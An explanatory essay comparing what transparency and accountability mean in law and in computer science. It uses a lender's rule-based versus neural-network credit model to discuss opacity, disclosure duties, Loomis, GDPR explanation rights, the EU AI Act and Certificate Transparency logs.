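# What transparency and accountability mean in law and in computer science

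## What could the maker of a machine know about it?

Transparency and accountability are principles that lawyers and computer scientists both apply to machines that make or shape decisions about people. Transparency means, roughly, that outsiders can find out that a machine exists, what it does and how it does it. Accountability means that some person or organisation must answer to somebody else for what the machine does, and may face consequences. People usually demand both from the maker, meaning whoever designed and produced the machine, and they assume that the maker has information to give. How much it can tell them depends on how it built the machine and on what they ask.

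### A lender and its two programs

Suppose a lender receives several thousand loan applications a month and wants a computer to sort them. The lender builds its own program, a set of instructions that a computer carries out, so it is both maker and user. The input is the information about one applicant, and the output is "approve" or "refuse".

In one version, the credit department writes down a rule that approves applicants if their monthly income is at least three times the monthly repayments and they have not defaulted on a debt in the past 24 months. A programmer turns the rule into a few lines of code. An applicant with no recent defaults who earns €3,000 a month passes if the repayments are €900 a month, because three times 900 is 2,700, but fails if they are €1,100.

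The department's sentence is the specification, a statement of what the program is supposed to do. Suppose the programmer types "more than" where the sentence has "at least". The program then refuses an applicant with an income of €3,000 and repayments of €1,000, which the specification does not allow, and anyone can show the mistake by comparing the code with the sentence. In *Accountability in Computer Systems* (2020), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll separates this kind of correctness, fidelity to a specification, from the question of whether the rules are the right ones. A program could apply the three-times rule without error even if the rule were a poor way to decide who gets a loan. Real lenders use scores not much more complicated than this. The German credit bureau SCHUFA now publishes one that adds up the points earned on twelve criteria to give a total on a scale from 100 to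 999.

In the other version, nobody writes a rule. The lender gathers 200,000 old loans, with forty items of information about each borrower and a record of whether the borrower repaid. It chooses a neural network, a type of program in which layers of simple calculating units pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first unit's result counts in the second unit's sum. With forty inputs, two layers of 200 units and a single output unit, the network has 40 × 200 + 200 × 200 + 200 = 48,200 weights. The network outputs an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the applicant will default. The lender approves every applicant whose estimate is below 0.05.

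Training sets the weights. They start as random numbers, so the first estimates are useless. A training program then runs old loans through the network, compares each estimate with what the borrower did, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the estimates fit the old loans well and the lender freezes the weights. The result is a learned model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the largest AI models also learn from data instead of hand-written instructions, and that training, not a programmer, finds the patterns each layer picks out.

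The learned model has no specification like the one the credit department wrote. "Approve the people who will repay" states an aim, but nobody can use it to determine the right answer for a particular applicant on the day she applies. The model is also trained only to make small errors on old loans, which went only to people the lender had accepted. More generally, Bengio and colleagues note that training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend. Kroll argues that when people leave the details of a rule to the system, the rule doesn't get the scrutiny that engineers and policymakers give to rules they write themselves, and it is hard to disclose because nobody fixed it in advance.

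### Construction and behaviour

Logicians can define a collection intensionally, by giving a rule for membership such as "the positive even numbers below ten", or extensionally, by listing its members: 2, 4, 6 and 8. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, applies this distinction to software. People understand a system intensionally when they know what its designers meant it to do, how they built it to do that, and why they built it that way. They understand it extensionally when they have measured its inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll wants both kinds of understanding because people who need the design records seldom get them, and because designers have trouble foreseeing how a system will interact with the world.

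The maker of a machine may have two kinds of knowledge about it. Knowledge of construction covers the design, the parts, the data, the choices and the reasons for them. Knowledge of behaviour means knowing the output for each input the machine can receive.

| Question | Written rule | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Why does income count? | The credit department had a reason and can give it | Income was in the files, and training attached weights to it |
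| What happens to an applicant with €3,000 income, €900 repayments and no default? | Approval; the rule settles it | The lender has to fill in the other thirty-seven items and run the program |
| Can a higher income ever turn an approval into a refusal? | No, whoever the applicant is | Looking at the weights does not tell; the lender must search for such a case, or build the model so that none can exist |

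A lender that knows how the written rule is constructed also knows how it behaves. The lender doesn't need a list of applicants and decisions, because two conditions cover them all. It can even vouch for properties that hold for every input, which programmers call invariants, such as the one about higher incomes. This is easy only for short programs. Hand-written software can run to millions of lines, and tests only sample what it does. The lender also can't learn from the rule how many of the people it refuses would have repaid, because that depends on the borrowers.

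With the learned model, having one kind of knowledge no longer means having the other. The lender knows a great deal about construction: which loans it used, which forty items, how many layers, what training procedure, and the exact value of each of the 48,200 weights. It can give reasons for most of these choices, but not for any single weight, because nobody chose it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "prediction opacity" for not knowing which real-world patterns a learned model encodes, and "learning opacity" for not understanding how the learning process arrived at that model. Both apply to the lender, so even its knowledge of construction is incomplete, because it doesn't know how training produced the final weights.

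The lender can learn the output for any applicant in a fraction of a second, but it has no summary of the model's behaviour. Even if all forty items were yes-or-no answers, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible applicants, and most of the items are not. In the logician's sense, the lender does have an intensional definition of its own decisions, since the weights determine every output exactly. But while a reader can see at a glance which numbers "the positive even numbers below ten" covers, nobody can see from 48,200 decimals how the lender will decide.

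Kroll gives the example of a credit model, which could easily learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and repay more often. Nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and Kroll holds that a critical review should reject such a model. If "quality of clothing" is one of the forty items, knowledge of construction is enough to catch the problem. If the network instead infers clothing quality from the shops where applicants spend their money, the list of items looks harmless, and only a study of the model's behaviour will reveal the problem.

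### Why a maker may have no answer

When a rejected applicant asks the lender a question and gets no useful answer, the applicant can't tell why. The lender may know the answer and be withholding it. It may not know, but be able to find out by spending money. Or the answer may be one that nobody can currently obtain.

In the familiar case, the maker knows the rule and keeps it secret. The lender with the written rule knows that the threshold is three times the repayments, but may prefer not to publish it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call this deliberate opacity and examine the two usual excuses for it, that competitors would copy the method and that applicants would game it. New York City's school officials give both for not disclosing how their admissions lottery works. The gaming excuse is weaker than it sounds because, on Cofone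 and Strandburg's analysis, disclosure seriously raises the risk only if the criteria are imperfect stand-ins for what the decision-maker wants to measure, if applicants can change them, if the change is worth the trouble, and if it makes people look more eligible without making them so. An applicant cannot undo a default from last year, and one who learns of the three-times rule and asks for a smaller loan has become a safer borrower. The remaining risk is the applicant who inflates her income for the month in which she applies.

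Much ignorance, by contrast, comes from not having looked. The lender may not know whether the learned model refuses people from one district more often than people with the same income elsewhere, but an analyst with the old applications could find out within weeks. Kroll recalls that the news organisation ProPublica, from outside, checked COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail decisions, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones, which nobody had observed before. Kroll also describes a model that researchers built to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as safer than the rest, though doctors knew the opposite to be true. The hospital had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well, and the model had learned from those results without taking the extra care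 into account. It took people who knew the hospital to see this. Some questions take more than an analyst's time to answer. To learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid, the lender would have to lend to some of them and wait.

Nobody, including a machine's maker, can answer some questions about it. The lender's network is small, and an analyst can learn a fair amount about it by changing one item at a time and seeing how the estimate changes. Suppose the lender instead gives each application to a general-purpose language model, an AI model that produces text, and asks it for a decision. Such models have billions or trillions of weights. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, partly because these models spread information across so many units that it is hard to isolate the ones responsible. Techniques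 for explaining the models' inner workings need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. The company that built the model could therefore examine every weight and still be unable to say why one application failed. Computer scientists also cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

The words "at present" and "yet" matter here. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) holds that virtually all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque both in practice, because they involve so many data points and weights, and in principle, because they form their own models of the patterns in the data. The first claim is hard to dispute. The reason given for the second explains why a maker starts out not knowing what its model has learned. It does not establish that nobody could ever find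 out, so it is safer not to assume that this kind of ignorance is permanent.

Other writers classify opacity differently. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, as *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises her, distinguishes intentional concealment, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between the mathematics of learned models and human-scale reasoning. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes, lists secrecy that protects an owner's investment, complexity that takes special skills to understand, and a "natural" opacity inherent in some deep learning methods. Both lists include cases where the audience lacks the skill to understand the system. An applicant who cannot read code learns nothing from the lender's code, but the lender may know exactly what it does, so the applicant's illiteracy is irrelevant to what a maker knows.

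Whether a maker is withholding an answer, has not looked for it, or cannot know it depends on the question, not the machine. The same lender may be hiding its approval threshold, may never have counted refusals by district, and may be unable to explain one odd decision. This makes it easy to pass off one of these situations as another. Cofone and Strandburg warn against taking claims of technical opacity at face value, because the decision-maker chooses the algorithm, and so controls how opaque it is, and a more explainable alternative often performs nearly as well. SCHUFA's new score shows that a maker can switch to a more explainable method. According to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*, the bureau used 250 criteria until March 2026, and critics had long called its method over-complicated and opaque.

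### What a duty to disclose can reach

A duty to disclose moves knowledge from someone who has it to someone who does not. If the lender is withholding its three-times rule, this duty is a complete remedy, because it requires the lender to tell the applicant what she needs to know.

If the lender has never looked, the same duty produces an honest "we don't know" and may discourage the lender from looking. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can choose how much to learn about the dangers of their products. Firms learn more when they may stay silent about bad news, because then looking cannot hurt them, whereas a duty to publish whatever they find gives them a motive not to look. The same result holds where firms are liable for carelessness, but under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm whether or not it was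 careless, the two disclosure rules are equivalent. A similar incentive affects what companies write down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points to common legal advice against putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer may read the file, and concludes that without a duty to document, developers have an incentive to suppress the record.

Cofone and Strandburg expect the reverse, that having to reveal information pushes organisations to understand and check their own systems. Both views can be right, because they may concern different duties. A rule that requires lenders to disclose what they know about refusals by district rewards a lender that never counted them. A rule that requires lenders to count refusals by district and publish the figures avoids this problem because it adds a duty to find out to the duty to disclose.

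Disclosure alone can help a little more if the lender has to hand over the model itself, and not just what it knows about the model. Outsiders can then run their own tests and may discover what the lender never tried to learn, though somebody still has to do the work and pay for it. Where nobody has a method that would answer the question, the outsiders are left with the same 48,200 numbers, or the same trillion, as the maker. A maker in that position can truthfully disclose only how it built the machine, what it has tried, and that it does not know the rest.

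## What does transparency mean in law?

Lawyers use the word "transparency" for several duties, which differ in who can get information and what they can get. Under open-government laws, anyone can see records that a public body holds. A duty to give reasons requires whoever makes a decision to justify it, usually to the person it affects. A duty of notice requires only that the person be told that a machine is involved, or what data about her it uses. Some laws also require the machine's maker to write documents that only a regulator will read. A maker can comply with one of these duties without informing anyone else. The lender with its two programs is a private company, so it doesn't have to show the public its records, but it may have to give reasons to a refused applicant and extensive documentation to a regulator.

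### Open records and reasons

The main open-government law in the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, requires federal agencies to give documents to anyone who asks, subject to exemptions. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) call this kind of openness "fishbowl transparency", a term that goes back to a 1983 memo on public access by the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. Fishbowl transparency lets the public see what officials are doing. Laws that open the meetings of federal commissions, or make agencies publish the regulations they propose, serve the same purpose.

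"Reasoned transparency", by contrast, concerns why the government acted. In American law, it comes from the Administrative Procedure Act and the due process clauses of the Constitution. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments, the Supreme Court held that a decision-maker should state the reasons for a decision and the evidence behind it. Courts can also strike down an agency's action as "arbitrary" and "capricious" if the agency fails to examine the relevant data or to explain how its choice follows from them.

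Reasons in this sense are justifications. A historian who wanted to know why an agency adopted a rule might ask which lobbyists the officials met, whereas a court asks whether the rule follows from the evidence and the statute, and why the agency rejected the alternatives. Much of what an expert can report about a learned model is closer to the historian's account of causes. For example, tracing a model's refusal to the weights that produced it would show how the refusal came about, but not that it was justified.

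The two kinds of transparency overlap, because an agency cannot justify a decision without disclosing what it decided and on what facts. Neither kind is absolute. FOIA has nine exemptions, including ones for trade secrets and law enforcement methods, so an agency that uses a learned model to choose which factories to inspect would presumably not have to reveal how the model works.

Coglianese and Lehr argue that learned models raise almost no new problems for fishbowl transparency. Agencies were buying secret products from contractors long before learned models, and they can write contracts that waive the secrecy. The harder question is whether an agency can give reasons for a decision that a learned model determines. Coglianese and Lehr think it can, quite easily, because American courts would accept an explanation of the model's purpose, design and basic functioning, which requires knowledge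 of construction. Their view seems right when someone challenges the agency's choice of model. It is less convincing when a person has lost a benefit. Procedural due process is supposed to give her a fair chance to correct errors, and a description of the model's general design does not tell her which fact counted against her.

In the Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, Hannah Bloch-Wehba objects that technical work on explainable AI, and the idea of an individual right to an explanation, replace transparency's public purpose with the narrower one of informing individuals. Congress passed FOIA so that citizens and the press could take part in governing, whereas regulators' other ways of getting information from companies were never meant to help the public participate. A city could clearly explain its software's decision to every person it flags, and residents still couldn't judge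 whether the city should be using the software. Bloch-Wehba also observes that individual explanations suit vendors well, because they can provide them without giving up their trade secrets. The same objection applies to proposals by Kroll and other computer scientists to prove to people that a system followed its rules, since the rules themselves could stay secret.

Bloch-Wehba concedes that open-records law does not work well. Businesses now make the overwhelming majority of FOIA requests. The Act covers only records that an agency "controls", and courts have often read this to exclude software that the agency licenses from a company. When the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA had to answer dozens of requests, but requesters could not get the records of the contractor mainly responsible for the shuttle. One survey found 157 uses of AI in federal agencies, nearly half of which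 came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman filed their own requests at the state and local level and found a big gap between the importance of the algorithms and the public's access to them. Bloch-Wehba would close the gap by making openness a condition of government contracts. Coglianese and Lehr, who are far less worried about the subject, mention the same solution.

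Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) add in *Reclaiming transparency* that disclosing a document is more reliable than explaining it, because outsiders who get only an explanation see what officials chose to tell them and cannot check it. Raw records are harder to read, but journalists, lawyers and researchers can read them on behalf of everyone else. This is a good argument for disclosing minutes, contracts, training data and test results, but a weaker one for disclosing the weights of a large model, which experts cannot read either.

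### A secret score in a sentencing court

In February 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis after a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen vehicle. Before sentencing, the court ordered a report from COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica later tested. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate how likely he is to offend again, on a scale from one to ten. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) recounts that the judge told Loomis the assessment had identified him as a high risk to the community, and sentenced him to six years in prison. The judge also cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. Loomis and his lawyer could see the scores but not how the program had calculated them, because the company that made COMPAS treats the method as a trade secret.

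Loomis appealed, arguing in part that this secrecy denied him information the sentencing court had relied on. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The company had published the list of variables, and the scores came from Loomis's own answers and public data about his criminal history. The court found it sufficient that he could check the accuracy of the questions and answers in the report. It did require future reports to warn of the score's limitations, including the secrecy of the method.

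Checking the inputs will catch a conviction that belongs to someone else, but not a bad or unfair formula. Loomis also complained that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court replied that this made the score more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex, though it acknowledged some uncertainty about how the program used the information.

The maker of COMPAS could have explained the score, but the law did not require it to. Coglianese and Lehr note that COMPAS does not appear to be a learned model, and the company's manual describes the violence score as an equation that weighs a history of violence and noncompliance against age, age at first arrest and education. Coglianese and Lehr read the judgment as a sign that authorities can lawfully use algorithms without revealing everything about them. But it is one state court's ruling, and the court's answers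 to Loomis's other complaints depended on the score being only one factor in his sentencing.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law starts from the protection of personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and most public bodies since 2018, makes transparency one of its basic principles. It requires organisations to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner", as quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). Several articles impose specific duties based on this principle when a machine makes a decision.

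Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person herself, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. In both cases it must tell her, without being asked, if it uses automated decision-making, and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to the same information on request, even after the decision. Article 22 gives her a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which she has explicitly consented. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, she can still put her point of view, contest the outcome and demand that a human intervene.

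None of these articles contains the words "right to an explanation". The closest wording is in recital 71, part of the preamble, which mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the right did not exist, because a recital helps courts to interpret a law but does not bind anyone. They also argued that Articles 13 and 14 apply before there is any decision to explain, so the "logic involved" can only mean how the system works in general, and that the identical words in Article 15 should mean the same. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that this was the wrong way to frame the question, because the rights work in combination, and a person who does not understand a decision can hardly contest it. The EU's data protection authorities leaned towards the narrower reading. Chesterman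 reports that in their guidelines they called for information about the consequences of the processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision".

The argument that Articles 13, 14 and 15 require the same information because they use identical words had a weakness. Radtke notes in *Right to explanation* that the Court of Justice had earlier called Article 15 a genuine right of access, unlike Articles 13 and 14. A person who asks for their own information would gain little from getting the general notice again.

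In the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court held that a credit bureau's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A bureau in SCHUFA's position therefore has to answer for its own score and cannot argue that only the bank makes a decision.

The dispute over the explanation reached the Court in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. She asked for the logic involved, and the data protection authority took her side. In 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by giving her neither meaningful information nor adequate reasons for withholding it. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that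 decision, thought the agency had already told her enough, so CK went to court again.

The agency told CK that her credit rating was particularly good, but the profile it had generated rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. Richard de la Tour (2024) describes this contradiction in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his opinion as Advocate General, an adviser to the Court of Justice. Busuioc and colleagues fear this kind of outcome from transparency by explanation. The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need to understand her profile and check what she had been told. He listed the data used, the mathematical formula, the functions that gave each item its value, and at least 25 comparable profiles of other, named people from the same period. The agency objected that its algorithm was a trade secret. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

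The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. Ropes & Gray note in their summary that a detailed description of every step would not be enough either, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which lawyers and computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation.

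A lender can give a counterfactual without understanding the 48,200 weights in its learned model. It only needs to know how the model behaves near one applicant, which it can find out in seconds. Suppose the model puts her chance of default at 0.07, above the limit of 0.05. The lender can run the model again with her income raised by €100, then €200, until the estimate falls below the limit, and tell her the figure. But with forty items, there will usually be many combinations of changes that would have got her the loan, and the lender chooses which to mention. The "principles actually applied" are harder to provide. The lender with the written rule can state them, but the lender with the learned model has none to state. Shortly after the judgment, Data Protection Report (2025) said it was not yet clear how difficult black-box algorithms would make compliance.

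Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person receives. Unlike in *Loomis*, the maker does not have the final decision on what stays secret. The ruling would not have helped Loomis himself, even in Europe, because the GDPR does not cover the processing of data by authorities prosecuting crimes.

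Whether CK gained much is debatable. The Vienna court had itself pointed out that if only a judge sees the secret, the person affected cannot check it. *Dun & Bradstreet*, a commentary whose subtitle calls the ruling "a pyrrhic victory", similarly criticises the exclusion of in-depth technical information and the burdensome balancing procedure. Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, argues that trade secrets should justify a refusal only in exceptional cases. Data Protection Report questions whether the authority or court will have the expertise to understand the secret. Still, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the judgment as having settled the old dispute, and Radtke considers it settled for the time being.

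### What a refused borrower learns in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. This "adverse-action notice" must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet internal standards is not enough. The regulation's sample form offers reasons such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and the official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If the refusal draws on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose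 any credit score the lender used.

The American duty is broader than the European one in that it applies whether a person or a machine refused the loan, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. But the American notice contains less information. The lender must give the actual reasons for the refusal, but the commentary does not require it to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An American in CK's position might get four short phrases, without the explanation CK could demand of how the agency had used her data.

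A lender with a written rule can produce those phrases from the rule. A lender with a learned model has to work out which of forty items mattered most, because the model does not supply a ranking. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, took the position that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. The European Court likewise refused to accept complexity as an excuse, so both authorities in effect make the ability to explain a condition of using the model.

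The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive also gives European borrowers a right to an explanation of automated credit assessments. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the directive's wording is so similar to the GDPR's that courts can use one to interpret the other.

### Files for the regulator

The EU's AI Act requires transparency toward several audiences. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of these duties.

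| Article | Who must act | What the article requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider of a high-risk system | Technical documentation that lets authorities check compliance | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | A design and instructions that let deployers interpret the output and use it properly | Postponed to the same dates |
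| 50 | Providers and deployers of certain systems | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, marking synthetic content, disclosing deepfakes | Applies |
| 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content | Applies |
| 86 | Deployer of a high-risk system | An explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | Unclear |

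Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, both give 2 December 2027 as the new date when the Act's high-risk rules start to apply to credit scoring and the other uses on its high-risk list. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were on the market before then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking synthetic content in a machine-readable way. The duties in Article 53 have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers who neglect them.

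Article 86 comes closest to the GDPR's right to an explanation, and it is the hardest provision to pin a starting date on. According to Legal 500, the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 would seem to apply to it. But only people affected by a high-risk system have the right, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1, which does not apply until December 2027. A refused borrower who relied on Article 86 today would probably face an argument about whether the lender's system counts as high-risk yet. She would do better to use the GDPR, which takes priority where it already provides the right. Radtke thinks that, after C-203/22, Article 86 will matter mainly for explaining the AI system's role in the wider decision-making procedure, including how several systems interacted.

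The documentation required by Article 11 is more detailed than anything an applicant could expect to receive. It covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, and the tests and their results. But it goes to the authorities, who must keep it confidential. Busuioc and colleagues, writing about the draft Act in 2022, objected that it governed information mainly by keeping it secret. Article 53 partly answers this objection by requiring the makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The transitional rules also exempt the lender's learned model from the high-risk duties if the lender puts it into service before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design afterwards.

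California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of those risks and states to what extent outside evaluators took part. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

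SB 53 requires separate disclosures to the public and to an authority. The incident reports are exempt from California's open-records law. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe and justify the omission and keep the full text for five years. The statute gives nobody a right to an explanation of an individual output, but it does require large developers to assess the risks of their models and publish a summary. This partly avoids a problem with a bare duty to disclose, which developers could meet by not investigating the risks. However, the statute largely lets developers choose their own tests, so what the public learns depends on how thorough those tests are.

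### Which remedy for which opacity

Chesterman's three kinds of opacity each call for a different legal response. Proprietary opacity, as in *Loomis*, is the easiest to remedy in principle. The maker knows the method, so a court can order it to disclose the information, as courts can in product cases. If the secret is valuable, the judge can restrict who sees it. Some American courts have gone further and excluded evidence from software whose developer would not reveal the formula. In Loomis's case, the obstacle was the court's unwillingness to order disclosure.

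Courts have long dealt with complex opacity, where the reader lacks the skills to understand the system, by appointing experts, as the Vienna court did for CK. France has tried to put the burden of explaining on the state. Under a 2016 law and a later decree, a person can ask a public body to provide, in "intelligible form", the parameters and weighting of an algorithm that it used in her case. Chesterman considers it exceedingly difficult to give an explanation that is both complete and intelligible to the average person without exposing trade secrets or helping people to game the system.

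Neither remedy is enough for natural opacity, which Chesterman attributes to some deep learning methods. The engineers behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could hand over everything they had and still not explain how it came up with its strategies. Chesterman leaves three options, which are to invent new forms of explanation, accept that some decisions will go unexplained, or keep machines out of certain decisions. The counterfactuals that the Court of Justice endorsed five years later are one of these new forms of explanation.

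Which of these is acceptable depends on what the opacity puts at risk. If the worry is that the machine makes bad decisions, people can judge it by its results, as doctors do when they prescribe a drug that has passed its trials although nobody is sure how it works. If the worry is discrimination, auditors can change an applicant's sex or race in the input and see if the output changes, though this will miss discrimination through other inputs. Chesterman's remaining category is decisions whose legitimacy depends on the reasoning being public, and sentencing is the clearest case. A counterfactual may be all a refused borrower wants, since it tells her what to change. But if the makers of COMPAS had told Loomis that a later first arrest would have lowered his score, he would have understood the explanation without being given a reason for his six-year prison sentence.

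## What does transparency mean in computer science?

Computer scientists also use "transparency" in several senses, which have even less in common than the legal ones. A network engineer, a security engineer and a researcher who studies learned models can mean unrelated things by it, and the network engineer's meaning is nearly the opposite of the lawyer's.

### Parts that nobody has to notice

Many services run on a distributed system, a group of computers that work together. According to *Distributed Systems* (van Steen, 2009), these independent computers should appear to users as "a single coherent system". Engineers call such a system transparent if it hides how the computers divide the work. Clean glass is transparent in the same way, because people look through it without noticing.

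*Object-Oriented Distributed Technology*, a set of lecture slides from Texas A&M University, defines several kinds of transparency by what each one hides. Location transparency hides where an object is, and failure transparency hides that something broke and recovered. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge include application programmers among the users who should not have to notice what is hidden. The notes add that failures are hard to hide because part of the network can fail without anyone reporting it.

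Suppose the lender keeps copies of every loan application on computers in Dublin, Frankfurt and Virginia. When its program requests a file, whichever computer is free sends it. If the Frankfurt computer breaks down, another takes over and the program keeps running. An engineer would call this transparent because the programmer never has to know where the file was. A data protection lawyer would want to know the file's location, because the GDPR requires an organisation to tell people if it intends to send their data outside the European Economic Area.

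### Published code and public logs

Programmers also call software transparent if its maker publishes the source code, the text that programmers write. If the lender published the few lines that apply its three-times rule, any programmer could check them. Large programs are much harder to check by reading. The learned model's code would show little more than how to multiply and add, because the decisions depend on the 48,200 weights.

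Security engineers use "transparency" for public records that nobody can alter without being detected. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, protects people who visit websites. When someone opens a bank's site, the browser uses a certificate to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. A certificate is a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files, and a dishonest or careless authority can issue one for a site whose owner never asked for it. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of false certificates, which prompted engineers to design a public record of certificates.

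The Certificate Transparency project describes the process on its website:

1. A site's owner asks an authority for a certificate, and the authority checks that the owner controls the site's name.
2. The authority sends a draft to several public logs, which different organisations run. The draft contains a marker that makes browsers reject it.
3. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.
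4. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the owner.
5. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari look for at least two timestamps before they accept the certificate.
6. Monitors, which anyone can run, read the new entries and alert owners to certificates that they did not request.

The logs have to be append-only, meaning operators can add entries but can't change or delete them. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies how outsiders can check this. The method uses hashes, short fingerprints computed from data. Finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible.

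Suppose a log contains seven certificates. The operator hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that the fourth certificate is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: one for the third certificate, one for the first two together and one for the last three together. Anyone can combine them with the hash of the fourth certificate and check whether the result matches the published root. For a log with a billion entries, thirty hashes are enough. Outsiders can check for later changes with similarly few hashes. An auditor who saved the root when the log had four certificates needs only one more hash to confirm that the same four are still at the start of the longer log.

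These proofs have a gap, because a dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different people. Laurie and colleagues therefore concede that users have to trust each log to some extent. They also state that the logs only let people detect false certificates, not prevent them, so somebody has to check the logs. According to *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), by the network company Cloudflare, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission between February 2024 and August 2025 for the numerical address 1.1.1.1, where Cloudflare runs a service. Fina had submitted them to public logs, but Cloudflare, which itself runs a log and a monitor, did not notice them until outsiders reported them in September 2025. Its monitor did not raise alerts for numerical addresses, and its staff could not keep up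 with the volume of entries about its other names. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

Publishing every certificate can also reveal information that customers want to keep private, because a certificate contains the site's name. DigiCert, another authority, used to let customers keep certificates out of the logs for this reason. It ended this option on 1 June 2026, after Google's Chrome browser began to require authorities to log every certificate.

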